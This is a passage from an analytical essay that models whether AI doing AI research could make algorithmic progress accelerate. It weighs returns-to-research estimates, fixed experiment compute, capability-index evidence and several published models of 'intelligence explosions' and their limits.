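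METR's October assessment is harder to fit to the equation, because METR attributed most of a 1.9-fold acceleration in the scores of Anthropic's models to AI. With s at 1/3 and λ at 0.6, labour would have to rise about 25-fold to speed up progress that much, well beyond any reported productivity gain. If METR is right, labour probably has a larger exponent than in the illustrative case, or AI helps in ways that don't resemble extra labour. With s at 0.67, for example, a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.7-fold. The equation predicts that the speed-up would then fade, so Anthropic's rate of improvement would decline over the next year or two unless its AI labour kept growing.

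### Epoch AI's capability index

A surge of labour across the leading labs should eventually show in the capabilities of the best models. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. That is roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and well before coding agents were in wide use. From September 2024 to early September 2026, when Epoch AI's figures end, the top score rose in a straight line at 14 points a year. A large, sustained boost from AI labour in 2025 or 2026 should have made the line steeper.

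Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of the size of the bend. They find that the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, and they assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it as much as an equal increase in compute. Doubling the growth rate of efficiency, from threefold to ninefold a year, would then make the index rise about 21 points a year instead of 14. The difference would be easy to see after a year or two.

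A one-time gain would be much easier to miss. The full 3.1-fold gain from thirty times the labour is worth about seven points, and only about four of them arrive in the first year. A fourfold rise in labour adds about three points in total. All of these are smaller than the ten-point uncertainty ranges of individual models. The straight line is therefore good evidence against a sustained doubling of algorithmic progress across the field, but weak evidence about one-time gains. The line could also stay straight while algorithmic progress accelerated, if training compute grew more slowly over the same period.

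### Whether the labour keeps coming

People who expect AI to transform research generally expect it to keep adding research labour, rather than add it only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, estimates that the world's total research effort is growing at under 5% a year, and that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. It predicts that this gap in growth rates will persist after AI systems match human researchers. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding inference has risen 100-fold, which also suggests continued growth, though a share can't keep rising that fast for long.

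Part of this growth comes from adding chips, which the fixed-compute case rules out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* breaks recent AI progress into a 4.5-fold yearly rise in training compute, a threefold gain from more efficient training, and another threefold gain from improvements made after pretraining. With the number of chips fixed, only the last two could continue. Both come from better software, so the lab's extra labour would have to come from its own discoveries.

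## Adding the feedback from better software to more AI labour

When AI systems do a lab's research, better software gives the lab more researchers without more chips. If a new method halves the compute each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and the larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner. Progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

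The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This would be a huge one-time increase in labour, but any lasting acceleration depends on how quickly the workforce grows afterwards.

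### Deriving the exponent on A

Suppose AI does all the research labour, so that

L = A × K

where K is the inference compute for research, which stays fixed. A is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model, so this assumes that running a model gets cheaper as fast as training one. The published estimates, 3.2-fold a year for running and 2.7-fold for training, make that a tolerable approximation.

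In the labour-only version of Jones's equation, putting A × K in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (A K)^λ A^φ = δ K^λ A^(λ+φ)

Since φ is 1 − β, the exponent on A is 1 + λ − β. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ K^λ A^(λ−β)

K is constant, so the growth rate changes only when A changes. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

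Now give experiment compute its own place in a Cobb-Douglas mix, and hold it fixed as well:

dA/dt = δ [E^(1−s) (A K)^s]^λ A^φ

(dA/dt)/A = δ E^(λ(1−s)) K^(λs) A^(sλ−β)

Better software still multiplies AI labour, but labour is only part of research effort, so progress accelerates only if sλ is greater than β. This is a much harder condition to satisfy.

Finally, suppose that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips run A times as many experiments. Both inputs then grow with A. Their exponents, s and 1 − s, add up to 1, so the condition is again that λ is greater than β.

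The table applies this to the illustrative lab (s = 1/3, λ = β = 0.6). AI does all the research, the lab's chips stay fixed, and its efficiency initially grows threefold a year.

| Version | Progress accelerates if | Exponent on A in the growth rate | Growth of A after 1, 2 and 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, labour and compute fixed | never | −0.6 | 2.3, 4.1 and 11-fold |
| Labour only | λ > β | 0 | 3, 9 and 243-fold |
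| Experiment compute fixed and separate | sλ > β | −0.4 | 2.5, 4.8 and 18-fold |
| Software also stretches experiments | λ > β | 0 | 3, 9 and 243-fold |

Two versions are exactly on the boundary, where the lab keeps tripling its efficiency every year with no new chips or people. Progress would accelerate if λ were slightly higher and slow down if it were slightly lower. With experiments fixed, the feedback helps, but progress still slows down, with each doubling of efficiency taking 1.3 times as long as the one before.

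The last version counts the drop in compute needed per experiment twice if β is estimated from past progress with experiments measured in physical chips. In the illustrative case, removing the double count raises β from 0.6 to 1.0, and a λ of 0.6 no longer passes. The correct test for a β estimated this way is sλ > β.

### Why experiment compute cuts the returns by about three

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so the condition with fixed experiments is s × r > 1. With s at 1/3, r has to exceed 3. The illustrative lab's r is only 1. When its efficiency doubles, its AI labour also doubles, but its research effort rises by only 26%, while the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last.

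Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI gave an r of 1.3 when they counted only researchers, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Counting compute lowers r to 0.95. Experiment compute doesn't grow in the feedback loop, so r must also be multiplied by labour's share, s. If s is one-third, the result is 0.32. If s is 0.67, the same growth rates give 0.74, and s would have to be above about 0.84 for the result to reach 1.

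With s at 1/3, even a tenfold yearly efficiency gain, the estimate for the whole process of building a model, gives only 0.67, short of the threshold of 1. OpenAI's efficiency would have had to grow about 31-fold a year to reach it.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that past growth rates can't show what happens when labour multiplies and compute doesn't, because the two have always grown together. The calculation also assumes that labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. If they are complements, labour's share of effort shrinks as AI researchers multiply, and the feedback weakens further. If they are substitutes, the share rises towards 1 and the labour-only condition eventually applies.

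### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson reach the opposite conclusion. They consider AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and find that software has probably been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown. They therefore expect the feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns. If it does, they think the first such systems could produce much more advanced ones within months on the same hardware.

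Their estimates of the speed of progress vary widely. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota and every four months for Go, both far faster than for image recognition. For language models they use six months, which falls between an eight-month estimate for training and a faster one for running costs. They also think efficiency may be the smaller part of software progress, since most of AI's economic value in the past decade came from new abilities.

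Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles, the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They suggest that better algorithms could help with both, because these have historically reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. Each generation of AI could then run them faster than the last. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, suggest other workarounds. AI researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments, choose approaches that need fewer experiments, or improve one model repeatedly after pretraining instead of training a new one from scratch.

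The most important argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same compute supports more experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this argument fails if researchers have to test ideas near the frontier, because better algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier run.

The other weakness is that counting only researchers as the input attributes to them progress that extra chips made possible. Eth and Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on either compute having mattered little or the workarounds being very effective.

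Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if the optimistic view were right. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With labour as the only input, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

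A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means that twice as many researchers find more than twice as many ideas. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 lengthens the year and a half to nearly two years. Experiment compute matters far more than this change in λ. If the original values applied to a lab with fixed experiment compute and s at 1/3, the exponent would be −0.54 instead of 0.39, and each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long as the last. For two of the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for r also include values below 1.

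### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop with a measure of what AI can do, so they don't have to specify how labour and compute combine. They write the condition as a product:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort from using an AI system that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's capability index. The index gains 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If r is 1, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research over 15% more productive.

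Nobody has measured u directly, so the estimate here is a rough one based on past gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped engineers up at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

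The 9% is probably too high, since the smaller gains in METR's survey would give only 2–4% a point. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a gain on human tasks raises total research output by less than the gain itself, because labour is only one input. If s is 1/3, even a fourfold gain in labour gives about 3%.

But 9% is an average, and what matters is the current value. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average could also hide a recent jump. If AI had contributed nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent figure would be 17%, which passes. Anthropic's tests of research decisions also suggest a rise. Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the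 time in April 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate u that doesn't rely on self-reports. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of one more index point, measured in extra copies. Older estimates imply that one point is worth 15–30% more inference compute. For the product to reach 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, or all of it at the lower estimate. These estimates combine separate studies of older models, so they are a weak basis for a forecast. They do suggest that the share of spending that goes to AI labour is one of the most useful numbers to watch, and labs could easily publish it.

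The threshold would also be higher if part of past progress came from growing training runs, because r would then be lower at fixed compute. With an r of 0.58, the value for runs held at a small fixed size, the loop would need about 27% a point.

### More researchers or better ones

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same exponent, 1 + λ − β, but objects to calling the result an "intelligence explosion". In L = A × K, better software lets the same compute run more AI researchers but doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the outcome an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems would presumably also work on making themselves more intelligent.

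An equation for intelligence would need a scale, and Ord points out that there is no agreed one. Chess programs have improved steadily in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so measured in odds they have improved exponentially. Whether AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Using algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem because it has natural units, but the equation then leaves out intelligence.

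In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI doubts that extra copies can make up for lower ability. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, Ord's lower bound holds only for AI that can already do every research task.

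Tadepalli's own model divides research tasks between AI and humans. Better software lets the same chips do more of the automated work (efficiency) and increases the share of tasks that AI can do (capability). The tasks are complements, so efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly.

- If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant but the human tasks hold everything up.
- If only capability improves, the lab spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

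The efficiency condition is again that returns must exceed 1, and he estimates them at 1.07. The capability condition is that the share of tasks only humans can do must shrink fast enough. To estimate this, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. The horizons METR measures have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. After removing the part of the trend due to larger training runs, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

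Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for his inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects how he chose the ranges.

The capability figure assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Research judgement may be difficult to automate even in tasks that take minutes, and counting a task as automated at a 50% success rate is generous. Other assumptions could make the model understate the acceleration. It treats AI that chooses experiments better than any human as merely more efficient, which leaves out the acceleration from superhuman judgement, and it never lets AI automate research completely.

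A bigger omission is experiment compute, since the 49% figure assumes that AI labour is the only input to research. If experiments were a fixed input and labour had an exponent of 1/3, the efficiency returns would fall by a factor of three, and even the top of his 95% range would drop from 2.52 to 0.84. Almost none of the 200,000 combinations would then produce an explosion.

### Feedback through several technologies

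When a lab's software loop is too weak to accelerate progress on its own, progress may still accelerate if AI also improves the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, analyses networks of technologies that help one another. Cunningham and colleagues explain the method, which is to list the technologies and record in a square table, or matrix, how much a 1% improvement in one raises the flow of new ideas in another. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

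Suppose AI researchers work on both software and chips, and their number rises in proportion to improvements in either. If experiment compute stays fixed, progress accelerates when the returns to AI labour in software and in hardware add up to more than 1, even if neither technology would accelerate by itself. Software contributes 1/3 in the illustrative case, so hardware would have to contribute more than 2/3. But better chips would also run more experiments, which lowers the hardware requirement to 0.4.

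Chan and colleagues also report, from the same paper, that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks those would be.

In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let AI earn revenue that pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better. This loop could accelerate progress without new algorithms, and they point out that it already operates within single companies. But it no longer holds compute fixed, and it is limited by how quickly hardware can be built. New chip designs have to be manufactured, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. Software loops take months at most stages, so hardware probably can't contribute much to an acceleration that lasts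 only a year or two.

### Why any acceleration must end

Taken literally, the equation makes efficiency infinite in finite time when the exponent on A is above 1. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first nine doublings take about 17 months, and the infinitely many that remain take less than two months more. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then.

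It may fail first because each trip round the loop takes time. By the ninth doubling in that example, efficiency is doubling every two weeks, while frontier training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one trip the generation time. He shows that progress can't reach infinity in finite time unless generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement from each trip. If each trip took at least a month and multiplied efficiency by a constant factor, growth would settle into a very fast exponential. Ord expects something like this, with a period of acceleration while AI replaces slow human steps, then steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

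The plateau comes from limits on A. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, and a model with a given level of ability needs some minimum number of calculations to do its work. As labs approach such limits, r has to fall below 1, whatever its value today. Jones's equation with a constant β contains no such limit, so a modeller has to add one. One simple way is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/M), where M is the highest physically possible efficiency. With Chan and colleagues' values and labour only, growth keeps speeding up until A reaches 28% of M, less than two doublings from the limit, so this ceiling would barely slow an acceleration before the end. Other limits could take effect much earlier, such as the best result that one kind of network can achieve, or a lack of data on subjects where AI can't check its own answers.

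Ord concludes that we can't tell from the returns to research over any short period whether progress will keep accelerating, because those returns may later fall, or new methods may raise them. This makes it hard to detect an explosion from its early stages.
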